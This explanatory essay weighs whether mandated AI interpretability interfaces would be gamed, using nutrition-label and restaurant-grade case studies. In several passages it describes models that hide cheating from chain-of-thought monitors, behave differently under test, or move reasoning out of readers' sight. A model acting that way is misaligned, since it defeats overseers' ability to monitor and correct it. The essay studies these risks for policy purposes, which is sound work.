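# Would required interpretability interfaces for AI be gamed as disclosure rules have been?

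## What a required interpretability interface is and what counts as gaming it

Interpretability is the study of why an AI system produces the outputs it does. This is hard to work out because nobody writes a modern AI system's rules by hand. Developers train a neural network, a very large set of numbers, on data until it performs well, and training doesn't produce a description of how the network works. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei compared the process to growing a plant, where the grower chooses the water, light and trellis but cannot predict the exact shape. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the frontier developers, which are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

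An interpretability interface is a part of an AI system, or a tool attached to it, that shows people why the system produces its outputs. The readout is what the interface shows in a given case, such as a list of reasons for refusing a loan, a page of reasoning text, or a set of active concepts inside the network. Faithfulness is how closely the readout matches what caused the output. A readout can be clear and plausible but unfaithful, and the person reading it often has no way to tell.

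Some researchers and policy groups want governments to require such interfaces, or at least to stop developers from removing the ones that exist. That would be a new kind of disclosure rule, like the long-standing ones that require food makers to print nutrition labels, listed companies to publish their risks, and factories to report toxic releases. Some firms responded to these rules by improving their products, while others improved only their paperwork. A firm games a disclosure rule when it improves what it reports without a matching improvement in what the report is meant to measure.

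### Three forms of interface

The oldest form of interpretability interface gives reasons for a single decision. When a lender's model turns down an application, for example, the applicant receives a short list of reasons, such as low income or a short credit history. Laws already require reasons for some decisions, including credit decisions, and Amodei notes that this requirement keeps opaque models out of mortgage assessment altogether. If the model is simple enough, a person can read the reasons directly from it. Otherwise, a second program can estimate afterwards which inputs mattered, but the estimate may be wrong.

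A preserved chain of thought is another form of interface. The chain of thought is the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step. To get further, it writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step. Long reasoning therefore has to pass through text that people can read. Monitorability is how well a reader of that text can tell what the model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls it a "fragile" opportunity for AI safety.

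The chain of thought is a fragile interface because a developer can build a model that needs to write down less of its reasoning. In September 2026 *The Information* reported that OpenAI had done something like this with GPT-6 Astra, using a "looped" design that lets the model do more of its reasoning internally. As Hashim recounts, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, a 2023 model that could do little in one step. He did not deny the looping. OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model, recorded "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". A rule that protected this kind of interface would therefore have to restrict which designs developers use, whereas a nutrition label rule only specifies what food makers print.

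The most intrusive form of interface would give a regulator a readout of the model's internal states. Researchers can identify patterns of activity in a network that correspond to recognisable concepts, and can strengthen or weaken them to see what changes. The long-run hope is for something like a brain scan that would reveal a tendency to deceive before the model acts on it, but today's tools recover only part of what goes on inside. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million such patterns in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and suspects that even a small model holds a billion or more, which would mean the researchers had found about 3 percent at most.

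No law yet requires a developer to preserve a readable chain of thought or to open a model's internal states to a regulator. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that even reporting on monitorability is voluntary. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) finds that the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires annual outside audits, but *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the auditors check whether a company follows its own published standards. The audits therefore would not require a readable chain of thought from a company that never promised one.

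In early December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier-AI bills before it and had passed none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bills' common core as government-supervised testing with a power to block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would also let a federal testing centre require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". A determined regulator might interpret that phrase as including a duty to keep an interpretability interface.

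### Who wants what

In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement to the US Senate, the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin asked for the most direct kind of mandate. She wants regulators to forbid black-box models in decisions that deeply affect someone's life, unless nobody can construct an equally accurate interpretable model. The rule would cover bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. Her case rests on the empirical claim that, for data that fits in a spreadsheet (tabular data), models small enough for an index card predict as well as deep learning. For example, neurologists estimate a critically ill patient's risk of a seizure by adding up points for features of a brain recording and looking up the total in a table. In a 2018 contest on loan defaults, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain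 it, because they thought an accurate interpretable model was impossible, but newer algorithms have since produced one.

If Rudin is right, opacity in these fields has no benefit, and its defenders should carry the burden of proof. Rudin rejects explanations added afterwards and calls LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that estimate which inputs drove a prediction, untrustworthy. But Rudin acknowledges that some tasks, including language generation, do benefit from very complex models, so the default would govern a parole score and leave a chatbot mostly alone. A lender that likes its black box could also get around the default by making a half-hearted search for an interpretable alternative and reporting that the search had failed.

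For chatbots and agents, the argument is about preserving the readable reasoning that already exists. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a September 2025 IAPS report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, treats this as a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept readable reasoning, yet each fears that a rival will drop it and offer the same performance for less money. The amount of coordination needed depends on the "monitorability tax", which the report defines as the overall cost to a developer of preserving monitorability, compared with the benefit to society. Voluntary agreements might hold if the tax is low but would be strained if it is high, and the report also considers domestic policy and international agreements, with verification measures for each. Whatever the size of the tax, the report calls for developers to publish monitorability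 tests and for governments to start building the means of verification.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* uses the phrase more narrowly, for the extra cost of running a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model can match the larger one's performance and is easier to monitor. This extra cost is one of the costs included in the IAPS definition.

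Davies and Bearman turn the IAPS programme into a list of things to report. They say chain-of-thought monitoring works only if five conditions hold. The text must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, it must be readable, and it must be faithful. A monitor reading it must catch harmful behaviour, and must do so better than a monitor that sees only the model's actions. They want developers to disclose an indicator for each condition, and to give qualified outsiders access to the raw text and relevant details of the model's design, because nobody can rerun the other measurements without the text. They ask only for disclosure, and concede that a developer could publish falling scores and do nothing about them. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, whose proposal Davies and Bearman summarise, would also require developers to show that any move away from the chain of thought does not degrade monitorability,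 and suggest that regulation might be one way to protect transparent designs.

The companies prefer norms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the leading developers' industry body, recommends that developers publish monitorability tests, favour designs that need the chain of thought for long reasoning, and avoid training the text to "look nice". It qualifies the last two with "all else equal". It also declines to recommend that developers publish raw chains of thought, arguing that an audience would push them to tidy up the text. This is an argument about gaming, and it suits the firms making it because a mandate would bind them, but it is still a reasonable argument against publication. It is weaker against giving a regulator confidential access, although a regulator with the power to fine would also put pressure on developers.

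In 2025, Amodei argued that a mandate to scan models made no sense "at least at this stage", because it was not clear what a law should tell companies to do. Amodei proposed instead that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Anthropic has since moved towards stricter enforcement. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, reports that the company drafted a federal bill under which a judge could block a release that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI asked Congress in September 2026 for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Both companies now want binding rules, but the reported terms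 concern what a model might do, and neither proposal reverses Amodei's position on mandating interpretability.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes milder measures: research funding, joint projects between agencies and laboratories, and a federal purchasing preference. Under the preference, agencies comparing bids would mark down systems whose inner workings they don't understand. The memo acknowledges that this requires ranking systems by interpretability, which is hard to define today. Gaming would be a concern here too, since a vendor that wants the contract has an incentive to make its system look interpretable.

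### Why governments require disclosure at all

Economists have a respectable argument that disclosure requirements should be unnecessary, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out in separate papers in 1981. Suppose that sellers know the quality of what they sell and can prove it at no cost, that they can stay silent but cannot lie, and that buyers know all this. Suppose also that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect 50 and pay 50. A seller with a quality of 80 would earn more by revealing it, so that seller does, as does everyone else above 50. The remaining silent sellers average 25, so those between 25 and 50 reveal their quality too. This repeats until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosure, and buyers correctly take silence as a sign of bad quality.

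Each assumption matters, and later economists relaxed them one at a time. In 1982 Boyan Jovanovic added a cost of disclosure. If that cost equals 10 points of quality, a seller at quality *t* gets *t* − 10 by disclosing and *t*/2, the average quality of the silent group, by staying silent. The two are equal at 20, so sellers below 20 never disclose. In 1985 Ronald Dye considered sellers who may not know their own quality. If half of them don't, buyers can't tell whether a silent seller is ignorant or hiding a low quality. Buyers then pay about 41 for an undisclosed product, and informed sellers below 41 stay silent. Buyers may also be too trusting. In laboratory experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, people who received no information were not suspicious enough of the silence, and players with bad news profited from it.

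AI developers fail to meet nearly every condition of the ideal case. Disclosure hurts them commercially, because rivals can train their own models on a published chain of thought. They can plausibly claim not to know how faithful a chain of thought is, because researchers have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. Outsiders cannot easily verify what developers report, since most of the figures come from private tests. Buyers may also care less about readable reasoning than the theory assumes. A firm that buys a coding agent wants working code, and much of the harm from unreadable reasoning would fall on other people.

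Developers have nonetheless disclosed more than this list suggests. OpenAI published the bad news about Astra although no law required it to. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported something on each of the five indicators, but reported in full only on the last, the advantage over watching actions alone. Each company uses its own definitions and tests, so the numbers can't be compared. A mandate could require developers to report and to use a common measure, but it could not by itself make anyone read the results.

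Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied that problem in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a book about public transparency policies. In their account, a disclosure rule works only if users notice the information, understand it, and change what they buy or do because of it. The disclosing firms must then notice that change and respond as the rule intended. If any of these steps fails, the rule produces little besides documents.

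When a loan is refused, the obvious user of an explanation is the applicant, who may learn what to fix. It is less obvious who would use a chain of thought. Ordinary customers will not read it, and if the Frontier Model Forum gets what it wants, they will never see it. Journalists, analysts, auditors and researchers would then act as intermediaries, turning the disclosed data into something others can act on. Astra was an early test of this arrangement. Reporters and safety researchers noticed the decline and explained it, and a US senator, Chris Van Hollen, pressed OpenAI's chief executive about the model. OpenAI still released it, and Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. That is a fair reading of one case, but a company usually publishes a system card together with the model, too late for anyone's reaction to change that release, so the designs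 of later models will be better evidence.

### How a developer might respond

Firms have answered disclosure rules in a handful of recognisable ways. The AI examples here are invented.

| Response | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Real response | The firm changes the product or its conduct, as the rule intended | A developer abandons a looped design because the chain of thought no longer shows how the model reaches its answers |
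| Bunching | An unusual number of firms or products sit just on the favourable side of a threshold | The legal minimum for readability is 3.0 out of 4, and eleven of twenty models score between 3.0 and 3.1 |
| Changed reporting without changed conduct | The reported figure improves and the thing it describes stays the same | A developer switches its faithfulness test to easier questions, and the score rises for an identical model |
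| Behaviour specific to the test | The product behaves well under test conditions and differently in use | A model reasons in plain English on prompts like the inspector's and in private shorthand for customers |
| Boilerplate | Standard wording satisfies the rule and tells the reader little about the particular firm or system | Every refused applicant reads that "several factors in your profile" led to the decision |
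| Scope avoidance | The firm arranges or describes its activity so that the rule does not apply | A rule covers models above a certain size, so a developer splits one system into four smaller ones |

Changed reporting and test-specific behaviour are gaming in the ordinary sense. Bunching is a pattern in the data that may or may not result from gaming. A model that scores 3.0 may have really improved from 2.8, or someone may have rounded its score up. Only an independent check, meaning a measurement by someone the reporting firm does not control, can show which happened. Boilerplate and scope avoidance defeat the rule by leaving the reader without useful information, though they do not improve any reported figure.

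Gaming an interface doesn't require bad intent. Suppose a developer sees a model write that it will cheat on a task, and penalizes it in training for writing such things. The model may learn to keep cheating without saying so. Davies and Bearman cite research by Bowen Baker and colleagues on this training pressure. The readout improves even though the model still cheats, and the developer's staff may sincerely believe they have fixed the fault. A nutrition label can't fail this way, because nothing in the food adapts to what the label rewards.

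Drafters of a rule must also decide whether to specify the test. Davies and Bearman leave the method open, partly so that developers cannot aim at one known target. But this also lets developers choose whichever method makes their model look best, and it adds to the lack of comparability that Davies and Bearman criticize elsewhere. They hope that several indicators together will reveal gaming. For example, a model would look suspicious if it had excellent faithfulness scores but its harmful actions kept getting past the monitor. This check works only if the developer did not also choose the test for the monitor.

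## Nutrition labels

Food labels are close to the best case for a disclosure rule because any laboratory can measure sugar and salt, and shoppers see the label when they choose between products. Nobody can yet measure the faithfulness of an interpretability readout the way a laboratory measures sugar, so a trick that works on a food label would probably work better on an interpretability interface.

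### Chile's warning labels

In June 2016 Chile became the first country to require warning labels on the front of packaged foods. Black stop signs mark a product as "high in" sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat, and one packet can carry all four. Companies may not advertise these products to children under 14, and schools may not sell them, so companies have reasons to avoid the signs even if shoppers ignore them.

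The sign depends on how much of the nutrient there is in 100 grams or 100 millilitres of the product. The government announced three stages of limits in advance. These are the limits for sugar and calories:

| A sign is required above | June 2016 | June 2018 | June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar in solids (g per 100 g) | 22.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Sugar in liquids (g per 100 ml) | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Calories in solids (kcal per 100 g) | 350 | 300 | 275 |
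| Calories in liquids (kcal per 100 ml) | 100 | 80 | 70 |

The rule covers only products with added sugar, sodium, saturated fat, honey or syrup. Plain oats exceed the calorie limit but carry no sign.

Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, followed about 524,000 regular customers of Walmart-Chile, the country's largest food retailer, from May 2015 to March 2018. They matched each purchase with the nutrition table on the packet, using tables collected in early 2016 and in 2018. Per dollar spent, sugar fell from 27.3 to 24.9 grams (9 percent) and calories from 488 to 457 (6 percent). The drop lasted to the end of the data, almost two years later.

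To separate the shoppers' response from the companies', they repeated the calculation holding every recipe at its 2016 values. Purchases still became less sugary, so shoppers had changed what they bought. The actual fall in sugar was larger because companies had also changed their recipes. The study's main weakness is that the law took effect nationwide at once, so there was no unaffected group of shoppers for comparison.

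Shoppers switched from cereals with a sign to cereals without one, not from cereal to eggs, and sales of cereals with a sign fell by about 26 percent relative to the others. For soft drinks the gap was only about 10 percent. A survey in Argentina, which had no such labels at the time, suggests that the signs had less effect on soft drinks because shoppers already knew which ones were sugary. People's guesses about the sugar in soft drinks closely matched the truth (a correlation of 0.94), but their guesses about the calories in cereal were poor (0.23). *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023), an earlier paper on cereal alone, also found that the signs worked best when they gave shoppers new information. Cereals that people had wrongly believed to be low in calories lost about 40 percent of their sales relative to cereals without a sign, and the loss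 lasted. Where people already expected a lot of calories, sales recovered within about six months.

### How bunching shows up in the data

To detect bunching, researchers plot how many products contain each amount of sugar, before and after the rule. If companies are aiming for the limit, a new cluster of products appears just below it. In 2016, more than half of Chilean juices exceeded the limit of 6 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and there was no cluster at the limit. By 2018, most were below it. Among cereals, 55 exceeded the calorie limit in 2016. By 2018, thirteen of them no longer did, and eight of those were right at the limit. Restaurant inspection scores can bunch in the same way.

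Data from before the law are essential for judging its effect. Many Chilean milk products already contained 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres before the law, because whole milk naturally contains about that much. Anyone looking only at the later data would have wrongly attributed that sugar level to the law.

Better evidence comes from how products changed as the limits tightened. Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages*, used photographs of packages taken in Santiago supermarkets between 2015 and 2020. Before the law, a quarter of best-selling drinks had more than 8.0 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres. That figure fell to 5.6 when the limit was 6, and to 4.8 once the limit was 5. For yogurt, the equivalent figure fell from 13.1 grams to 9.9, against a final limit of 10, and by 2020 none of the best-selling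 yogurts needed a warning sign. These numbers are hard to explain unless companies were formulating products to fall just under the limits.

The share of all best-selling foods and drinks that would need at least one sign fell from 71 percent before the law to 53 percent in 2020. Rebolledo and colleagues judged every year's products by the final, strictest limits, so the share did not rise just because the limits tightened. The size of the fall also depends on which limits are used. Reyes, Taillie and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages*, applied the looser first-stage limits and found a fall from 51 to 44 percent in the first year.

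The improvement was uneven. Barahona and colleagues found that, among products that had been over the sugar limit, companies brought nearly all the yogurts below it but only about 5 percent of the cookies. A cheap sweetener can replace the taste of sugar in yogurt, but sugar also gives a cookie bulk, and without it the cookie may crumble. A company also gains nothing from a cut that leaves the product above the limit, and the median sugar content of sweet baked products in the supermarket photographs rose from 29.5 to 32.7 grams. A single legal minimum for readable reasoning would have the same flaw, because a developer whose model was far below it would have little reason to make a partial improvement.

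Whether labels are required also seems to matter. In Global Food Research Program's *Nutrient warning labels yield healthier food supply for Chile*, Rebolledo said that voluntary labels had produced minimal changes in recipes. A systematic review, *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, offers the explanation that companies in a voluntary scheme can label only their healthier products, or the ones that are easiest to reformulate. The review cautions that voluntary and mandatory schemes are not directly comparable. Still, AI developers who report voluntarily on monitorability can also choose what they show.

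### Was the bunching gaming?

The rule was mostly not gamed. The signs are meant to track sugar and calories, and the declared amounts of both fell. Companies made only the cuts that the law rewarded, but these were substantial. Cereals that bunched at the sugar limit had lost an average of 8.2 grams of sugar per 100 grams, far more than rounding could explain.

These figures come from nutrition tables that companies print themselves, so a cluster of yogurts at 9.9 grams could reflect generous measurement rather than new recipes. The ingredient lists suggest that the recipes did change. Barahona, Otero and Otero found new lists for 17 of the 20 cereals that companies had reformulated. Several of those 17 had added sweeteners: 47 percent had started to use maltitol, 35 percent stevia and 29 percent sucralose. But companies write the ingredient lists too, so this evidence is supportive but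 not independent.

In *Beyond Consumer Switching*, Jorge Alé-Chilet and Sarah Moshary studied the cereal market with different data and also found cereals clustered just below the limits. According to Chicago Booth's *To Encourage Healthy Eating, Make It about Rebellion*, they attribute more than half of the fall in calories to people who kept buying the same cereal after its recipe changed. These people benefited whether or not they looked at the sign. That is encouraging for interpretability interfaces, which few ordinary customers will read. But reformulation can backfire. If a company cuts the sugar in Froot Loops from 12 grams to 9 and people switch to the new version from a cereal with no sugar, they end up eating more sugar.

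Barahona, Otero and Otero estimated the value of these effects with a model in which shoppers care about taste, price and health but may be wrong about what a cereal contains. With signs alone, the average shopper gained the equivalent of $0.27 a year. Letting companies adjust their prices reduced the gain to $0.25. Letting them change their recipes as well raised it to $0.46, or 1.8 percent of spending on cereal, even though the new recipes cost more to make. Most of the benefit from the new recipes came from calories. For sugar, bunching made the absence of a sign less informative, because with more cereals just under the limit, the average cereal without a sign contained more sugar. In the model, this outweighed the benefit of the lower-sugar recipes.

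In the model, if companies never changed their recipes, the best sugar limit for cereal would be 16.5 grams per 100 grams, because that limit would give shoppers the most information. Once companies respond, the best limit is 8.5 grams, and the gain to shoppers is 20 percent larger. A regulator who expects bunching should set the limit where it wants products to end up.

The welfare estimate counts only sugar and calories as affecting health. It treats non-sugar sweeteners as a somewhat more expensive ingredient that does no harm, and Chile's warning labels ignore them too. Zancheta Ricardo, Corvalán and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in the Use of Non-nutritive Sweeteners*, followed 999 products through the first stage of the law. The share containing a non-sugar sweetener rose from 37.9 to 43.6 percent. Of the products that dropped below the sugar limit, 34.4 percent had begun to use one,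 compared with 2.8 percent of the rest. Rebolledo, Bercholz and colleagues (2022), in *Did the sweetness of beverages change*, estimated the sweetness of the drinks households bought and compared it with what earlier trends would have predicted. Sweetness from sugar was 14.5 percent lower, sweetness from sweeteners was 35.4 percent higher, and total sweetness was unchanged.

The law worked if its aim was to reduce sugar. But if it was meant to wean children off very sweet drinks, this substitution counts as gaming, because companies cut the sugar that the law measured without solving that problem. Zancheta Ricardo and colleagues say that researchers have not established the long-term safety of sweeteners, especially for children, or shown that replacing sugar with them helps people control their weight. Mexico partly addressed the substitution in 2020, when it approved warning labels that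 include a note about sweeteners.

There may have been other substitutions. Barahona and colleagues write that solid foods lost sugar "without offsetting increases in other nutrients", but a table in their appendix shows sodium rising by 206 milligrams per 100 grams in those foods. A few unusual products could explain that number, or it could be an error. If it is right, the increase is about half the final sodium limit.

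An AI developer under pressure to score well on one property of a readout could make the same kind of trade. For example, its model might write fluent, readable reasoning but do more of the important computation where no reader can see it. Regulators in Chile could at least find the sweetener on the ingredient list, which companies had to print anyway.

### Trans fat that rounds to zero

In Chile, companies changed the food to suit the label. American rules on trans fat show how a label can also legally hide what it is supposed to reveal. Trans fat raises the risk of heart disease, and most of it used to come from partially hydrogenated oils, which are vegetable oils that manufacturers have hardened. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that labels understated the "heart-unhealthy" fat in food because they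 left out trans fat. In July 2003, the FDA issued a final rule requiring labels to list trans fat on a separate line, starting in 2006.

Under the rule, a company must print 0 grams if a serving contains less than 0.5 grams, according to OFW Law's *Declaring Small Amounts of Nutrients and Dietary Ingredients on Nutrition Labels*. Even a scrupulous company whose crackers contain 0.4 grams per serving must therefore print a zero.

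Suppose that cookies, crackers and popcorn each contain 0.4 grams of trans fat per serving. Someone who eats three servings of the cookies, two of the crackers and one of the popcorn in a day has eaten 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 grams. The World Health Organization recommends keeping trans fat below 1 percent of calories, or about 2.2 grams a day for someone who eats 2,000 calories. This person has exceeded that limit by eating only foods labeled "0 g". The company also has an odd incentive, because cutting trans fat from 0.50 to 0.49 grams per serving changes the label, but cutting it from 0.49 to zero does not.

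Clapp, Curtis and colleagues (2014), in *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012*, checked the ingredient lists of 4,340 top-selling products for the oils. They found them in 391 products (9 percent), of which 330 (84 percent) were labeled as having 0 grams of trans fat. Cookies were among the worst, with the oils in 76 of 218 products and a zero on the labels of 68 of those 76. The actual amounts could have been anything from a trace to almost half a gram. Some of these companies may have cut their trans fat a great deal and stopped once they were under the threshold, as the Chilean yogurt makers did with sugar. But a Chilean yogurt with 9.9 grams of sugar still lists 9.9 grams on the back, whereas the American labels listed the remaining trans fat as zero.

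Labelling nevertheless seems to have removed a lot of trans fat from food. A 2019 meta-analysis by Shangguan and colleagues pooled the results of 60 studies, covering 111 separate interventions in 11 countries (Medical Xpress, *Front and center*, 2018). Products contained about 64 percent less artificial trans fat after labelling, by far the largest change in recipes that the researchers found. Sodium fell by about 9 percent. However, the trans-fat result comes from only three studies, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 38 to 91 percent.

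Other reviewers are less sure that labels caused the fall in trans fat. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* found a fall only for labels that endorse healthy products. *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions* found no empirical study that isolated the effect of printing trans-fat content. An English modelling paper, *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality*, cites a US market analysis in which average trans-fat content fell by 49 percent between 2007 and 2011. But in those years some American cities also restricted the oils restaurants could use, and the health risk was in the news. The label probably helped by letting companies advertise zero trans fat, but nobody has worked out how much of the fall it caused.

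Labeling did not eliminate partially hydrogenated oils from packaged foods. Clapp and colleagues found comparable products without the oils in every category they examined, which suggests that the remaining companies could have switched but had no reason to. In 2015 the FDA stopped treating the oils as safe, and most uses had to end by 2018.

### Sesame added on purpose

The FASTER Act of 2021 led to a stranger response. It made sesame the ninth major allergen that American food labels must declare, starting in January 2023. A bakery that made seeded and plain buns on the same equipment could either clean the equipment well enough to keep sesame out of the plain buns, which is difficult with small seeds, or add a little sesame flour to the plain buns and list it as an ingredient. Several bakeries and restaurant chains added the sesame because that cost less than preventing traces. Their labels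 were accurate, but people with sesame allergies lost foods they had been eating safely. The FDA discouraged the practice but accepted that it was legal.

The law made a declared hazard cheaper for companies than an uncertain one. They weren't gaming it in the usual sense, since nobody made a product look better than it was. A rule on interpretability could easily have the same effect. If it penalized developers for an undisclosed gap between a model's readout and its real reasoning, but accepted a disclosed gap, the easiest way to comply would be to warn that every model's readout may be incomplete, and developers could then stop trying to close the gap.

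### Who checks the label

American enforcement of nutrition labels is weak. Under the regulation that OFW Law quotes, a label counts as false if the food contains over 20 percent more calories, sugar, fat or sodium than the label lists, with a further allowance for laboratory error. A snack labeled as 150 calories can contain 180. When the FDA sampled foods in 1994 to check the new labels, it found errors in the vitamin figures. It later stopped random sampling. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2008 that the FDA had done only limited testing of nutrition figures between 2000 and 2006.

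Court action is rarer still, with only a few injunctions over the years. In 2013 a federal court barred Butterfly Bakery, a New Jersey company, from selling its products until it corrected their labels. FDA laboratories had found sugar in muffins labelled sugar-free and up to three times the declared amount of sugar in other products.

Without random sampling, nobody can say how common such cases are. The low number of injunctions might mean that most labels are accurate or that the FDA rarely checks. Large companies are probably careful because anyone can buy a packet and send it to a laboratory, including a rival, a journalist or a lawyer looking for a class action. Outsiders need the company's permission to test a chain of thought, but not to test food, so an interpretability rule with as few official checks as the nutrition label would be much easier to cheat.

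The United States still does not require a warning on the front of food packages. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a "Nutrition Info" box that would rate saturated fat, sodium and added sugars as low, medium or high. Large companies would have three years to comply after a final rule took effect, so no package would have to carry the box before 2028. The FDA expects the box to push companies to reformulate their products, according to *What is the Likely Impact of the Proposed Food and Drug Administration Front-of-Package Criteria on the Labeling of Foods?*, which calls the choice of just three nutrients "relatively crude".

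The proposed ratings would change at 5 and 20 percent of the recommended daily amount per serving. Chile's experience suggests that products would bunch just below both thresholds. Two thresholds would at least give companies with very sugary or salty products a nearer target than a single strict limit. But the box would not cover sweeteners, and because its ratings would be per serving, someone could again eat several "low" servings and consume a lot of sugar or salt.

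## Restaurant hygiene grades

A restaurant grade is a closer parallel to a faithfulness score than a nutrition label is, because assessing a kitchen's cleanliness requires judgement in a way that measuring the sugar in a yogurt does not. Public employees also grade the restaurants, rather than the restaurants themselves or auditors they pay, which is an advantage most proposals for AI lack.

### From an inspection to a letter

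In Los Angeles and San Diego, an inspector starts from 100 and takes off points for each violation. San Diego takes off four points for undercooked poultry and one for a missing hair restraint. A score of 90 or more earns an A, a score in the 80s a B, and a score in the 70s a C. New York adds points for violations instead, so a lower score is better. A score of 0 to 13 earns an A, 14 to 27 a B, and 28 or more a C. New York's rules are so detailed that thirty fresh mouse droppings in one area add six points and thirty-one add seven (Ho 2012, *Fudging the Nudge*). The restaurant must post its letter where people can see it before they walk in.

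The US Public Health Service proposed letter grades for restaurants in 1940, and about 400 American cities had them by 1951. Most cities later gave them up. Health officials doubted that an inspection of about an hour could represent a whole year, or that two inspectors would give the same kitchen the same score. Los Angeles County introduced grades in January 1998, two months after a television exposé of filthy kitchens, and New York City followed in July 2010.

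Scholars of disclosure admired the letter grade because diners see it at the door, when deciding where to eat, and need no training to read it. *Full Disclosure*, by Fung, Graham and Weil, rated restaurant grading as one of only two "highly effective" regimes. Even Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors who think mandated disclosure generally fails, made an exception for it. But almost all the evidence behind these judgments came from Los Angeles.

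### The Los Angeles hospital figures

In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the Los Angeles grades had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent. These admissions fell from 405 in 1997 to 351 in 1998 in the county but rose slightly in the rest of California. Jin and Leslie also compared them with admissions for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, which cleaner restaurants should not affect.

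Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted grading since then. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that people had cited the illness result in 61 percent of the debates that preceded such decisions. Campaigners still use a version of it. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, a page of advice for local policymakers, links the Los Angeles programme to a 13.1 percent fall in admissions.

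Ho and colleagues originally believed Jin and Leslie's result. They were planning a randomised trial of grading in Seattle and the surrounding King County, and wanted to know how large an effect to look for. Jin and Leslie had used hospital data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the series to 1983–2009 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law. Reported cases far outnumber hospital admissions. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles had about 1,700 confirmed salmonella cases a year but about 213 admissions.

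Data covering a longer period show one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. It peaked in Southern California around 1994, and the main cause seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Egg producers began testing and vaccinating their hens, and cases fell for years afterwards. Northern California had no such outbreak. Because salmonella made up 61 percent of the foodborne admissions in Jin and Leslie's data, admissions in Los Angeles would probably have fallen relative to the rest of the state even without grades.

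Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak but did not grade its restaurants. These are the reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people:

| | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (grades from January 1998) | 25.2 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no grades) | 24.8 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

In 1998, the year the grades arrived, the rate fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles and 41 percent in Orange County.

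Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying Jin and Leslie's statistical model to the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998, although none had changed its policy. The estimated effect of these imaginary grades was a drop in admissions of about a quarter, as large as the estimate for the real grades in Los Angeles.

They also found a fault in the model. In the late 1990s foodborne admissions were falling while admissions for other digestive disorders were rising. The model used a separate trend for each in Los Angeles but a single trend for both in the comparison area. When the comparison area is the rest of Southern California, foodborne admissions fell by 19 log points (roughly, percent) in both places and digestive admissions rose by 8 or 9 points in both, so grading seems to have made no difference. But the single trend makes both kinds of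 admission appear to fall by 5 points in the comparison area. Relative to that, foodborne admissions in Los Angeles appear to have fallen by about 15 points and digestive admissions to have risen by about 14, which the model combines into an apparent benefit of nearly 30 points.

With the fault corrected, the model still shows admissions falling by about 18 percent where grades were mandatory, compared with the rest of California. The effect disappears when the researchers use Southern California as the comparison, or when they include campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that Jin and Leslie left out.

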